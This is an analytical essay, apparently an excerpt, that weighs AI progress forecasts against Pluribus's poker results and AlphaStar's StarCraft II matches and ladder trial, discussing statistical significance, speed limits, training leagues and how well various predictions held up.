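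The estimates do not have to be accurate, because the corrections for good and bad luck cancel out on average. Poor estimates leave more noise but don't favour either side. AIVAT also averages over the other hands that Pluribus could have held, which is possible because Pluribus's strategy specifies how it would have played them. It does not correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. *AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

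The AIVAT correction in the Pluribus match was large, at 118 mbb/hand, but not suspiciously so. Based on the two standard errors, the luck that AIVAT removed had a standard error of roughly √(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 mbb/hand, so bad luck at least this severe would occur about one time in twelve.

AIVAT can mislead if someone chooses the estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this by tuning the estimates to the published Pluribus hands until all 14 players, human and machine, appeared to have won more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They conclude that researchers should fix the estimates in advance, but that the original Pluribus result was correct. Sandholm is not a neutral judge of that result, but there is no sign that he and Brown tuned the estimates. Nobody can repeat the full adjustment from the published hands,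 because it requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Without these, Kim and Sandholm's most precise estimate was −22 ± 75 mbb/hand, which neither confirms nor contradicts the win.

Even the adjusted result is only moderately strong. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than the humans. A two-tailed test, which also allows for it being worse, would give a p-value of about 0.056 and miss the usual significance threshold. The estimated win rate is also not very precise. The humans played 13 hands more than planned, and including them would raise it by about three points, to 50.9 mbb/hand.

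### One professional and five copies

In the other experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series Main Event in 2000, each played 5,000 hands. Each was paid $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies had no information about who the other players were, so they could not collude against the human. To further reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and compared the two results.

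| Match | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (combined) | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias only | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

The two experiments are more convincing together, with a joint p-value of about 0.002, so Pluribus was likely better than these professionals as a group.

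There is less evidence that Pluribus was better than the very best professionals. Ferguson's loss could easily be luck. *SpinGPT* (2025) mentions that one top professional finished roughly even with Pluribus. This was presumably Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash player in the world. He played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus after Brown and Sandholm had finished their paper. The humans also had less time to look for weaknesses than Libratus's opponents did. The 13 professionals in the main experiment averaged about 3,800 hands each, compared with 30,000 each against Libratus.

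*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on a program for Liar's Poker, also questions how well programs like Pluribus would play if everyone stayed in throughout a hand. Most players in a hold'em hand fold in the first betting round, which often leaves only two. This is a good reason not to generalize from Pluribus to other multiplayer games, but it matters less for the survey's forecast, since most players also fold early at the World Series.

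Pluribus clearly met the loose criterion. It probably also met the strict criterion in six-player cash hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds, but I am less confident in that than in Libratus's two-player result.

### Cash hands and tournaments

Pluribus played cash hands, with every player's stack reset to 100 big blinds before each one. The World Series Main Event is a tournament, where players who lose all their chips are out, the blinds rise, and prizes depend on finishing order. The strategy that wins the most chips therefore doesn't always win the most money.

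Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, study a tournament with three players left and prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. The standard way to value chips in this situation is the independent chip model (ICM), which sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips. With equal stacks, each player's position is worth $333,333. Suppose one player goes all-in and another must decide whether to call. A caller who loses gets nothing. A caller who wins holds two-thirds of the chips against one remaining opponent, which is worth

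*2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333*

Ignoring the blinds, calling raises the player's expected prize money only if the chance of winning is above 333,333 / 583,333 ≈ 57%. In a cash game, the threshold would be 50%. A player who called with a 52% chance would gain chips on average but lose about $30,000 in expected prize money.

Even the ICM is a simplification, since it ignores who must post the next blinds. Li and Huang calculated chip values directly from a version of the tournament in which players could only go all-in or fold, and the resulting strategy earned $214 more per hand than one based on the ICM. Pluribus could not take any of this into account. This was not unusual, since mainstream research on poker AI has generally ignored changing stacks, according to *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025).

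The opponents would be different too. The Main Event attracts thousands of entrants, many of them weak, and professionals make much of their profit by adjusting to weak players, such as someone who plays 95% of their hands. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents. It would still gain from their mistakes, but probably less than a professional would, so its advantage over the best humans could shrink or disappear in a weak field.

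This objection is not decisive, because the milestone requires an AI to play "well enough to win" the World Series, not to win it more often than any human. The sensible reading is that the AI must play tournaments about as well as the strong professionals who are serious contenders. Requiring an actual win would be too strict. In a field of 8,000, the average entrant has a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning, and a player with ten times that chance would need about 555 tournaments for an even chance of winning at least one. Reading the phrase as "could possibly win" would make the milestone trivial, because an average entrant could also win with enough luck.

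Pluribus did not demonstrate this, but the survey asked only when a leading lab could do it with a year's work, and there is a good case that one could have. At $144 per blueprint, computing separate blueprints for 50 stack sizes would have cost about $7,000. Larger tables and prize-based values would have required more work, but probably no breakthrough. If the milestone covers events in other kinds of poker, such as Omaha, those would have needed new blueprints too.

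### The forecast against July 2019

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that all three judges who considered the milestone agreed that Pluribus had met it in 2019. He uses the survey's three-year median and counts the forecast as exactly right. (Respondents to a repeat of the survey in 2022 put the same milestone in 2027.) The other versions of the 2016 forecast make the researchers look slightly too pessimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) refitted the 2016 answers and gives two further sets of dates:

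| Version of the 2016 forecast | 50% date | Pluribus's publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability median | mid-2019 | on time |
| Published aggregate | about January 2020 | 6 months early |
| Refitted, earlier version | early 2020 | 7 months early |
| Refitted, later version | mid-2021 | almost 2 years early |

None of these differences is large for a forecast by Grace and colleagues' 37 respondents. The later refitted version gives a 25% chance by about August 2019, so even by that version Pluribus was only somewhat surprising. If Pluribus met the milestone in July 2019, the task may have been feasible up to a year earlier, which would make the forecast look more pessimistic. But if tournament play needed another year of work, the feasible date is still about July 2019 under the survey's definition. The forecast would count as too optimistic only if the milestone required a demonstration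 in a real tournament.

### Poker programs since Pluribus

That demonstration never happened, partly because the researchers stopped working on poker. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called six-player poker the final milestone and said he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker". He and Sandholm also kept the code private because people play poker for money and could have used it to cheat.

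Commercial programs have gone further. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, from a company that sells poker training. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual competition between poker bots, by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues say it can play with varying stacks, with more than two players and in tournament formats, which supports the view that tournament poker was within reach. But their published results cover only two-player hands with stacks that reset to 200 big blinds.

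General-purpose language models are much weaker. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands, without tools or poker training, against GTO Wizard AI and adjusted the results with AIVAT. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/hand, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 ± 86 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 308 ± 45. GPT-4, which was almost three years older than GPT-5.3, lost 1,362 ± 256, about twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were of the same suit in about 2% of hands. It also re-raised before the flop (the first three shared cards) only with its best hands, which a good opponent would soon notice.

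Language models may close some of the gap when given poker knowledge that they do not reliably use by themselves. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, studied the benefit of giving models a poker solver. *PokerSkill* (2026) instead gave them written guidance and tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands each. It concluded that language models can play at expert level without a solver or further training.

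Public contests have mostly matched the models against one another, so they rank the models without measuring how good the best one is. In a contest of nine models, OpenAI's o3 finished first. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most of the models handled the game well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reported that each model played 3,799 hands and that o3 turned $100,000 into $136,691, finishing about $3,000 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If luck affected the results as much as in the Pluribus match, the standard error over that many hands is more than 140 mbb/hand, so the order of the leading models is weak evidence of which plays best. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* used a larger sample, with 17 models playing 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.

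Several of these contests are called tournaments, but the word refers to how the organisers ranked the models. The one SweetSoftPillow described was a cash game. Google DeepMind's February 2026 contest, which Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, was a knockout between eight models at two-player hold'em. None of these systems appears to have a published record against people in a large tournament with rising blinds. Li and Huang's experiment comes closest to tournament conditions, but it had only three players, and the language models served as opponents for the strategies under test.

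## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's matches against two professionals

StarCraft has had computer opponents since the original game came out in 1998, and for most of that time good players could beat them easily. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. Almost all of the later progress came from one project, which DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced in November 2016.

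### Forecasts of a first win over a professional

In WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), David Churchill guessed that a bot would need five years to beat a human, which points to August 2022. Churchill, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, had organised a leading competition for StarCraft bots and advised DeepMind on its StarCraft tools. The bots he knew were mediocre and mostly followed tactics their designers had written by hand. But he pointed out that many experts had given a similar timeframe for Go just before DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared. Some players were doubtful too, including the Korean StarCraft champion Lim Yo-hwan (BoxeR) in 2016.

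The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage was more optimistic. In January 2017 he gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He held this view loosely. He did not know how best to define such a win, thought it might require big breakthroughs, and picked the date partly because it made for a more interesting prediction. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that all his errors so far had come from expecting too much progress. For example, he had expected at least one of the top three bots in the annual StarCraft competition to use deep learning, but the best bot that did so came fourth.

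The last Metaculus median before the question resolved was 8 August 2019, between those two forecasts. Metaculus users had seen two more years of news than Brundage, but the news was not very encouraging. In March 2018 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the DeepMind project, said he did not know whether its agent would be able to beat the best humans. When asked at Blizzard's convention on 3 November whether people could play against it that day, he said it was still a bit early. According to PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2*, the agent was then winning half its games against the built-in opponent at "Insane" difficulty. It first beat a professional less than six weeks after the convention.

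### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar is a neural network that takes in a list of units and their properties and outputs commands. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. A program that started with random actions would almost never find a sensible plan, so DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people, using anonymised replays that Blizzard had released. The resulting agent beat the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays about as well as a mid-level human, in 95% of games.

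The next stage was self-play, in which a program can keep changing strategy without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock might switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, with each version beating the one before. StarCraft has similar loops, because an early attack beats a player who invests everything in the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and the economic player outgrows the defender.

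DeepMind addressed this by training agents in a league. It periodically froze the existing agents and added copies of them that kept learning. The new agents played against many members of the league, old and new, and reinforcement learning adjusted their networks to make winning more likely. An agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would therefore lose games to the frozen agents that still used it. DeepMind also gave agents different goals to keep the league varied. One might train to beat a particular rival, and another to beat the whole field while building more of a certain unit. Quick, risky attacks did well at first, but later agents abandoned them for other strategies, such as building extra workers to strengthen their economies.

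The league ran for 14 days and used 16 of Google's specialised chips for each agent. Some agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II, or about 10 million ten-minute games. Once trained, an agent could run on a single desktop graphics card.

To choose agents for the matches, DeepMind calculated the league's equilibrium mix, which is the mix hardest for any member to exploit. If a league had three agents that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, each would get a third of the weight. If a fourth agent beat each of them 60% of the time, it would get all the weight. DeepMind drew agents from this mix without replacement, so the professionals faced a different agent in every game, and a weakness they found in one game might be gone in the next.

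### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first played Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and beat him 5–0 on 12 December 2018. TLO normally plays Zerg, one of the game's three races, but AlphaStar had learned only to play Protoss against Protoss, so he played Protoss. He practised about a hundred games with it beforehand. Synced (2019) reported that he rated himself "not pro level" with Protoss, though probably in the top percentile of players. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar could beat professionals playing their main race.

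The second opponent, Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, was a fairer test. He specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. He also lost 5–0, on 19 December, to agents that had trained for another week. With the extra training, these agents had beaten the ones TLO faced in 94% of their league games. CDRinfo's *DeepMind AI Beats Professional StarCraft II Players* (2019) lists TLO as 44th in the world and MaNa as 13th. In Smithsonian Magazine, Churchill later compared the beaten professionals to NBA benchwarmers.

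Five games is a small sample and gave MaNa little chance to adapt. He said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

The matches used the normal version of StarCraft II, with all the Protoss units and buildings, so DeepMind's statement that they took place "without any game restrictions" is true of the game itself. But the agents could play only Protoss against Protoss, one of the six possible pairings of races, and the matches used a single map. DeepMind said the same training would work for the other races but had not yet shown this.

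*Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that the public knew nothing of the matches until 24 January 2019. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, relays MaNa's account of how DeepMind kept them secret. When MaNa arrived at DeepMind's office in his team's clothing, the project managers were alarmed and gave him and TLO DeepMind hoodies so that other people in the building would not guess what was happening.

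During the broadcast that revealed the results, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar. This version could see only about one screen of the map at a time and had to move its view around, as a person does. MaNa won by harassing it in a way it never learned to handle.

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts considers three explanations for the loss: the agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have trained for too short a time, or AlphaStar may have had obvious weaknesses all along that MaNa had now learned to exploit. Korzekwa favours the first two, because the new version seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. But he finds the third hard to dismiss. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, leaned towards the third. He told The Verge that the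 camera had removed some of AlphaStar's artificial advantage, but that the bigger problem was brittleness, because AlphaStar played badly when a human forced it into unfamiliar situations.

DeepMind played down the importance of the camera. It trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and found them almost equally strong. The camera version exceeded 7,000 points on an internal version of StarCraft's matchmaking rating. A commenter on the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* objected that this rating came from DeepMind's own league and not from games against people. This is a good objection, because if no agent in the league used MaNa's kind of harassment, an agent could reach a high rating without any defence against it. A single game against a human is not enough to determine how much the camera weakened AlphaStar.

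### Why average speed misleads

Most of the argument after the broadcast was about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's effective APM in short bursts was sometimes higher than either player's.

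The bursts were possible because of how DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed. According to Irpan, the caps were 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute. In numbers of actions, that is 50 in five seconds, 100 in fifteen and 300 in sixty. Nothing in these caps prevents an agent from using all 50 actions in the first two seconds, which is a rate of

*50 actions / 2 seconds × 60 = 1,500 APM*

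Viewers reported bursts of 900 and 1,500 actions per minute (APM), far more than they had seen from any human. An agent could act slowly in quiet periods and rapidly in battle and still have a modest average.

Human averages for actions per minute (APM) overstate how much a player is doing, because many of the actions achieve nothing. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached 615 APM and AlphaStar's reached 495. But Korzekwa found that MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peaks came in combat and consisted mostly of precise, useful commands. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own play against the built-in opponent, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM and he did about as well as before.

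Even useful human actions can be easier than they look. Serral, then one of the world's best players, once kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but he made about a third of those actions by holding down a key to repeat the same production order.

Korzekwa therefore tried to measure speed in combat alone. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, selected 15 tournament replays, and recorded the players' fastest five-second periods in and out of battle. He did the same for AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa:

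| Five-second peaks | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | often 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat | mostly 200–350, with none clearly above 400–450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest peak of AlphaStar in a win over MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it stayed above 500 for longer. Its accuracy was perfect because it sent orders directly to the game instead of aiming a mouse. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won.

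He cautioned that he is not an expert player and that he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, a serious problem when the periods are only five seconds long. A few human battles showed higher peaks, but these seemed to include production orders and repeated clicks, which he could not cleanly separate from the fighting. A different selection of players might also have included someone faster.

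AlphaStar's wins all included bursts of about 500 APM or more, but this does not prove that it needed them to win. A program that can act at that speed will do so whenever it helps, even in games it would have won anyway. To find out, DeepMind would have had to lower the APM caps, retrain the agents and play MaNa again.

Speed alone was not enough. Irpan points out that older bots used thousands of APM and were still far below professional level. AlphaStar also had to judge, many times a minute, whether to attack or retreat. But its speed and its strategy are hard to separate. It relied heavily on Stalkers, early units that can teleport short distances. Sturdier units called Immortals normally beat them. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar moved its Stalkers in and out of range so well that it gradually destroyed all his Immortals. Irpan suspected that such an army might work only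 with superhuman control. If so, the agents had learned a strategy that would be bad for a human player, and their choice of it is weak evidence that they understood the game better than MaNa did.

Not everyone thought speed was the main issue. In replies to AI Impacts' analysis, a former semi-professional player called the debate about APM misguided, and one commenter argued that AlphaStar's weaknesses were too large for StarCraft to be considered conquered. DeepMind did tighten the limits for a later online trial. Afterward, TLO told DeepMind (2019) that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

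### Seeing the whole map

In its ten wins, AlphaStar also had a better view than its opponents. It received data on every visible unit anywhere on the map at once, whereas a human sees one screen at a time, plus a small overview map, and must spend time and actions moving the view. AlphaStar still played with hidden information, because the fog of war hid enemy units that were out of sight of its own.

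This saved AlphaStar some actions and, more importantly, meant it could not overlook anything. Irpan gives the example of Dark Templar, soldiers that are invisible except for a faint shimmer. A busy player can easily miss the shimmer, but AlphaStar's data listed the unit and its position. When MaNa's Dark Templar came within range, AlphaStar immediately started building Observers, which can detect them. The view also made it easier to control several groups of units at once, as when AlphaStar attacked MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers.

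DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had in effect switched its attention between parts of the game about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. This is only a partial answer, because AlphaStar was switching where it acted and could still see the rest of the map.

### Settling the forecasts

AlphaStar met the loose criterion on 12 December 2018, or a week later if TLO's games are excluded because he was not playing his usual race. It did not meet the strict criterion because it was not limited to human speed or a camera view, played on only one map with one pairing of races, and did not face the best players. Even with human speed and a camera view, it would not have met the 2016 survey's condition that the program play from video of the screen.

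For forecasts of a first win over a professional, the loose criterion is the relevant one. Counting from MaNa's defeat, they compare as follows:

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | MaNa's defeat came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, 50% chance | January 2017 | end of 2018 | 12 days earlier |
| Churchill, best guess | August 2017 | August 2022 | about 3 years 8 months earlier |
| Metaculus, last median | by January 2019 | 8 August 2019 | about 7½ months earlier |

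Brundage's forecast came true, but at the end of 2018 only people who knew about the secret matches could have confirmed it. Anyone grading it then from public information would have marked it wrong.

Brundage had also bet $100 on his forecast against the blogger behind Nintil. The two agreed to settle the bet in May 2019, in case a result from 2018 became public late. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* still gives the outcome as "Unclear", because the bet implicitly assumed a fair match and AlphaStar may have won through faster input. That is reasonable for the bet, but Brundage's published forecast had no such condition. He had written that such a match could happen in many ways, and a professional did lose to an AI system before his deadline.

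However, the ruling does not affect Brundage's accuracy score. He graded himself with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability he gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25.

Churchill was surprised by the timing and told The Verge that AlphaStar had arrived at least a year before the most optimistic guesses he had heard. He had presumably not heard of Brundage's forecast, which was public and almost exactly right. Riedl was less surprised and called the victory "a matter of time". Irpan thought so too, since DeepMind had been publishing StarCraft research for years, but he had not expected the agent to be so strong. People who followed the field could expect an eventual win and still be far off about the year.

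Soon after the broadcast, Korzekwa informally surveyed a wider group about when they had expected AI to play at this level. He got 20 usable answers from Facebook friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group. Eight people had expected it around then, seven had expected it later, one had expected it sooner, and four had no expectation. When he gave more weight to those who knew more about StarCraft and AI, the average expected date was nine months after the announcement. This suggests only mild surprise, but the respondents already knew the result, and people tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to the truth than they were.

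The survey also asked how long it would take to reach a much harder target, an agent that sees only the pixels on the screen, has human speed and reactions, and is very clearly better than the best humans. The median answer was two years, or early 2021, close to the 2016 survey's fixed-probability median of mid-2021 for parity with the best players. The average weighted by expertise was a little under four years. Korzekwa warned that he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers, and five of the 20 respondents had ties to AI Impacts. Still, the respondents seem to have thought DeepMind could soon do without AlphaStar's unfair advantages. They rated its peak speed and its view of the map as the two most important reasons for its wins over MaNa, yet most expected a program to manage without either within about two years.

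Irpan was even more confident. In February 2019 he predicted that within a year AlphaStar could beat any professional, with any races on any maps, in a best-of-five series if DeepMind took away only the whole-map view. He put the chance above 50% even if DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's speed further. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019), he noted that DeepMind had since added such restrictions, so only the second prediction still applied.

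## StarCraft II: the online ladder trial and the unbeaten top players

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind tested a new version of AlphaStar without most of its advantages in sight and speed. The program played European players on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, and they were not told which opponent it was. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature* on 30 October, reports that the final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked opponents and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It did not beat the best player in the world, and no program is known to have done so since under comparable limits.

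### Tighter limits on sight and speed

The new AlphaStar could play as and against all three races. It also had a camera view, though its input was still not the screen image. The game's software sent it an overview map and a list of units, leaving out some details of enemy units outside the camera's view. Moving the camera counted as an action, so AlphaStar had to choose which part of the map to view.

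Public descriptions made AlphaStar's camera limit sound stricter than it was. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the notice inviting players to take part, said that AlphaStar could only move units to places within its view. Oriol Vinyals likewise said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that it could not act outside the camera. But according to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map and target off-camera locations more accurately than a person can. They add that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from humans, who lack them.

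The camera made the game harder. Agents trained only to imitate people beat the built-in Elite opponent in 87% of games with a camera and 96% without one. In January, DeepMind had reported almost no difference between its two fully trained agents, one with a camera and one without, so the disadvantage may shrink with training.

The new speed limit was 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. An action meant a complete command, including the choice of units and target, which DeepMind says StarCraft's own counter can record as up to three actions. The limit is therefore hard to compare with the earlier caps, but Blizzard said that it was tighter, including for short bursts. Vinyals and colleagues also report how many effective actions per minute StarCraft recorded, a count meant to leave out pointless clicks:

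| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | Humans, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar was slightly faster than the humans on average and had much lower peaks, but the human peaks are probably inflated. The highest, for a Zerg player, was 4,166 actions per minute, or almost 70 a second, which is faster than anyone can click. Holding down a key to repeat an order, as Serral did in the example from AI Impacts' study, could produce such a figure. AlphaStar therefore no longer had an obvious speed advantage, but it wasn't necessarily slower than people in battle.

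Letting the program act faster did not make it stronger, at least in short training runs on one map. Agents at the chosen limit had a rating of 1,540 against a set of computer opponents, and halving the limit lowered this by only four points. The rating was 1,411 with twice the limit and 1,392 with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may spend their training on perfecting their control of units and learn fewer strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits were introduced, the program would often favour a single unit and end the game with one perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more varied soon afterwards.

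TLO had helped set the limits, and DeepMind cites his approval as evidence that they were fair. His approval is not independent, because he was also a member of the team and an author of the *Nature* paper, but the reasons he gave are specific enough to be useful. He said that AlphaStar now missed things when he attacked in several places at once, and that it sometimes blew up its own units.

### What the exploiters do

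DeepMind also changed AlphaStar's training league. The earlier league already included agents with different goals, but the new one had agents whose only job was to find weaknesses. David Silver, who co-led the project, compared these agents to a boxer's sparring partners (Kahn 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*).

The league had three kinds of agent:

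- **Main agents**, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They are the agents that played on Battle.net.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, play against the current main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, look for strategies that beat the whole league.

An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. If it discovers that a main agent leaves a gap in its defensive wall, it can send units through in every game, even if the same plan would lose to most other opponents. The main agent keeps losing until it learns to close the gap. Vinyals gave this kind of explanation when TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar plugged a hole in its wall with a single unit.

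When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of training time, a frozen copy of it joins the league. The exploiter then restarts from the network trained only to imitate humans, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness.

The main agents spent about half their games against frozen players from the league. Vinyals and colleagues weighted the choice of opponent towards those that an agent had trouble with:

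*chance of facing opponent B is proportional to (1 − chance of beating B)ᵖ*

The number *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If *p* is 2 and an agent beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If all old opponents were equally likely to be chosen, one that beat the agent with a rare trick would be only one among hundreds, and the agent could mostly ignore it. Most of the remaining games were against current main agents, and up to 15% were against old players that the agent had forgotten how to beat and past exploiters that still gave it trouble.

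The exploiters seem to have helped a lot. In short training runs, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with a 284-point advantage should win about 67% of games. Over the full training run, main agents also improved against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league, such as an early attack with flying units. But those opponents were programs too, and people may find weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

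The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players, but it still relied heavily on human games. In the short runs, agents trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that started from human play and that DeepMind rewarded for staying close to it.

### Ratings from 30 games

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages. After imitation alone, it was better than 84% of ranked players. After 27 days in the league it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days in the top 0.15%. Each final agent played 30 games:

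| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Approximate number above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 63 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 126 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 216 |

The last column is based on Vinyals and colleagues' figure of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Together they won 61 of 90 games, but the Protoss agent won 83% of its games, while the agents for the other two races won 60%.

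Battle.net tries to match players with opponents of similar strength, so the ratings are more informative than the win rates. The chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated *s* is roughly

*Φ((r − s) / 568)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the ratings are equal. To check their calculations, Vinyals and colleagues applied the formula to TLO's last 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, almost exactly what Battle.net reported. TLO had lost all five games in December, but against the new version the formula makes him a slight favourite over the Protoss agent, at 54%, and a strong one over the Zerg agent, at 81%.

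The best players were further ahead. Against an opponent rated 7,000, the top of the scale on the paper's chart, the formula gives the Protoss agent about a 10% chance of winning a game and less than a 1% chance of winning a best-of-five series. With 30 games, the ratings have a margin of error of roughly 250 to 300 points either way. Even at the upper end of that margin, the agent would lose most of its games against such a player.

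The trial was closer to the full game than the December matches, but it did not cover all of it. Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four of the seven maps that AlphaStar had trained on. AlphaStar also played only in Europe. In *Where's AlphaStar?*, Gong (2019) notes that South Korean players had long dominated StarCraft, although the gap was closing. AlphaStar's place in the European top 0.15% therefore does not show that it was in the top 0.15% worldwide.

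### Why DeepMind hid the accounts

Players could opt in to the trial, and most did, but nobody was supposed to know which games were against AlphaStar. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. An opponent who recognised the program might try something strange to see what happened.

Players soon found AlphaStar anyway. Three accounts had "barcode" names, made up of capital I's and lower-case L's, which look almost identical in the game. Many people use such names to hide their identity, so the names alone were not enough to identify a program. But Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that replays showed actions a person would find extremely difficult. Gong adds that the accounts never appeared to use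 control groups, which let people select a set of units by pressing a key.

Gong reported that the three accounts had won 53, 53 and 52 of their 60 games each, or 88% overall. That is higher than the final version's 68%, although the accounts were played by a weaker version from the middle of training. They had started without a rating and beaten many weak opponents on the way up. Gong also wrote that DeepMind had removed all restrictions, which is the opposite of what it had done.

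Vinyals and colleagues consider the trial's secrecy compromised after 50 games, and they stopped that stage while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and regularly switched accounts.

Anonymity made the test more controlled, but it also protected AlphaStar, because opponents could not study its old games and plan around its habits as professionals do with a known rival. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. The Stratego program Ataraxos faced a much harder test, because its opponent had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

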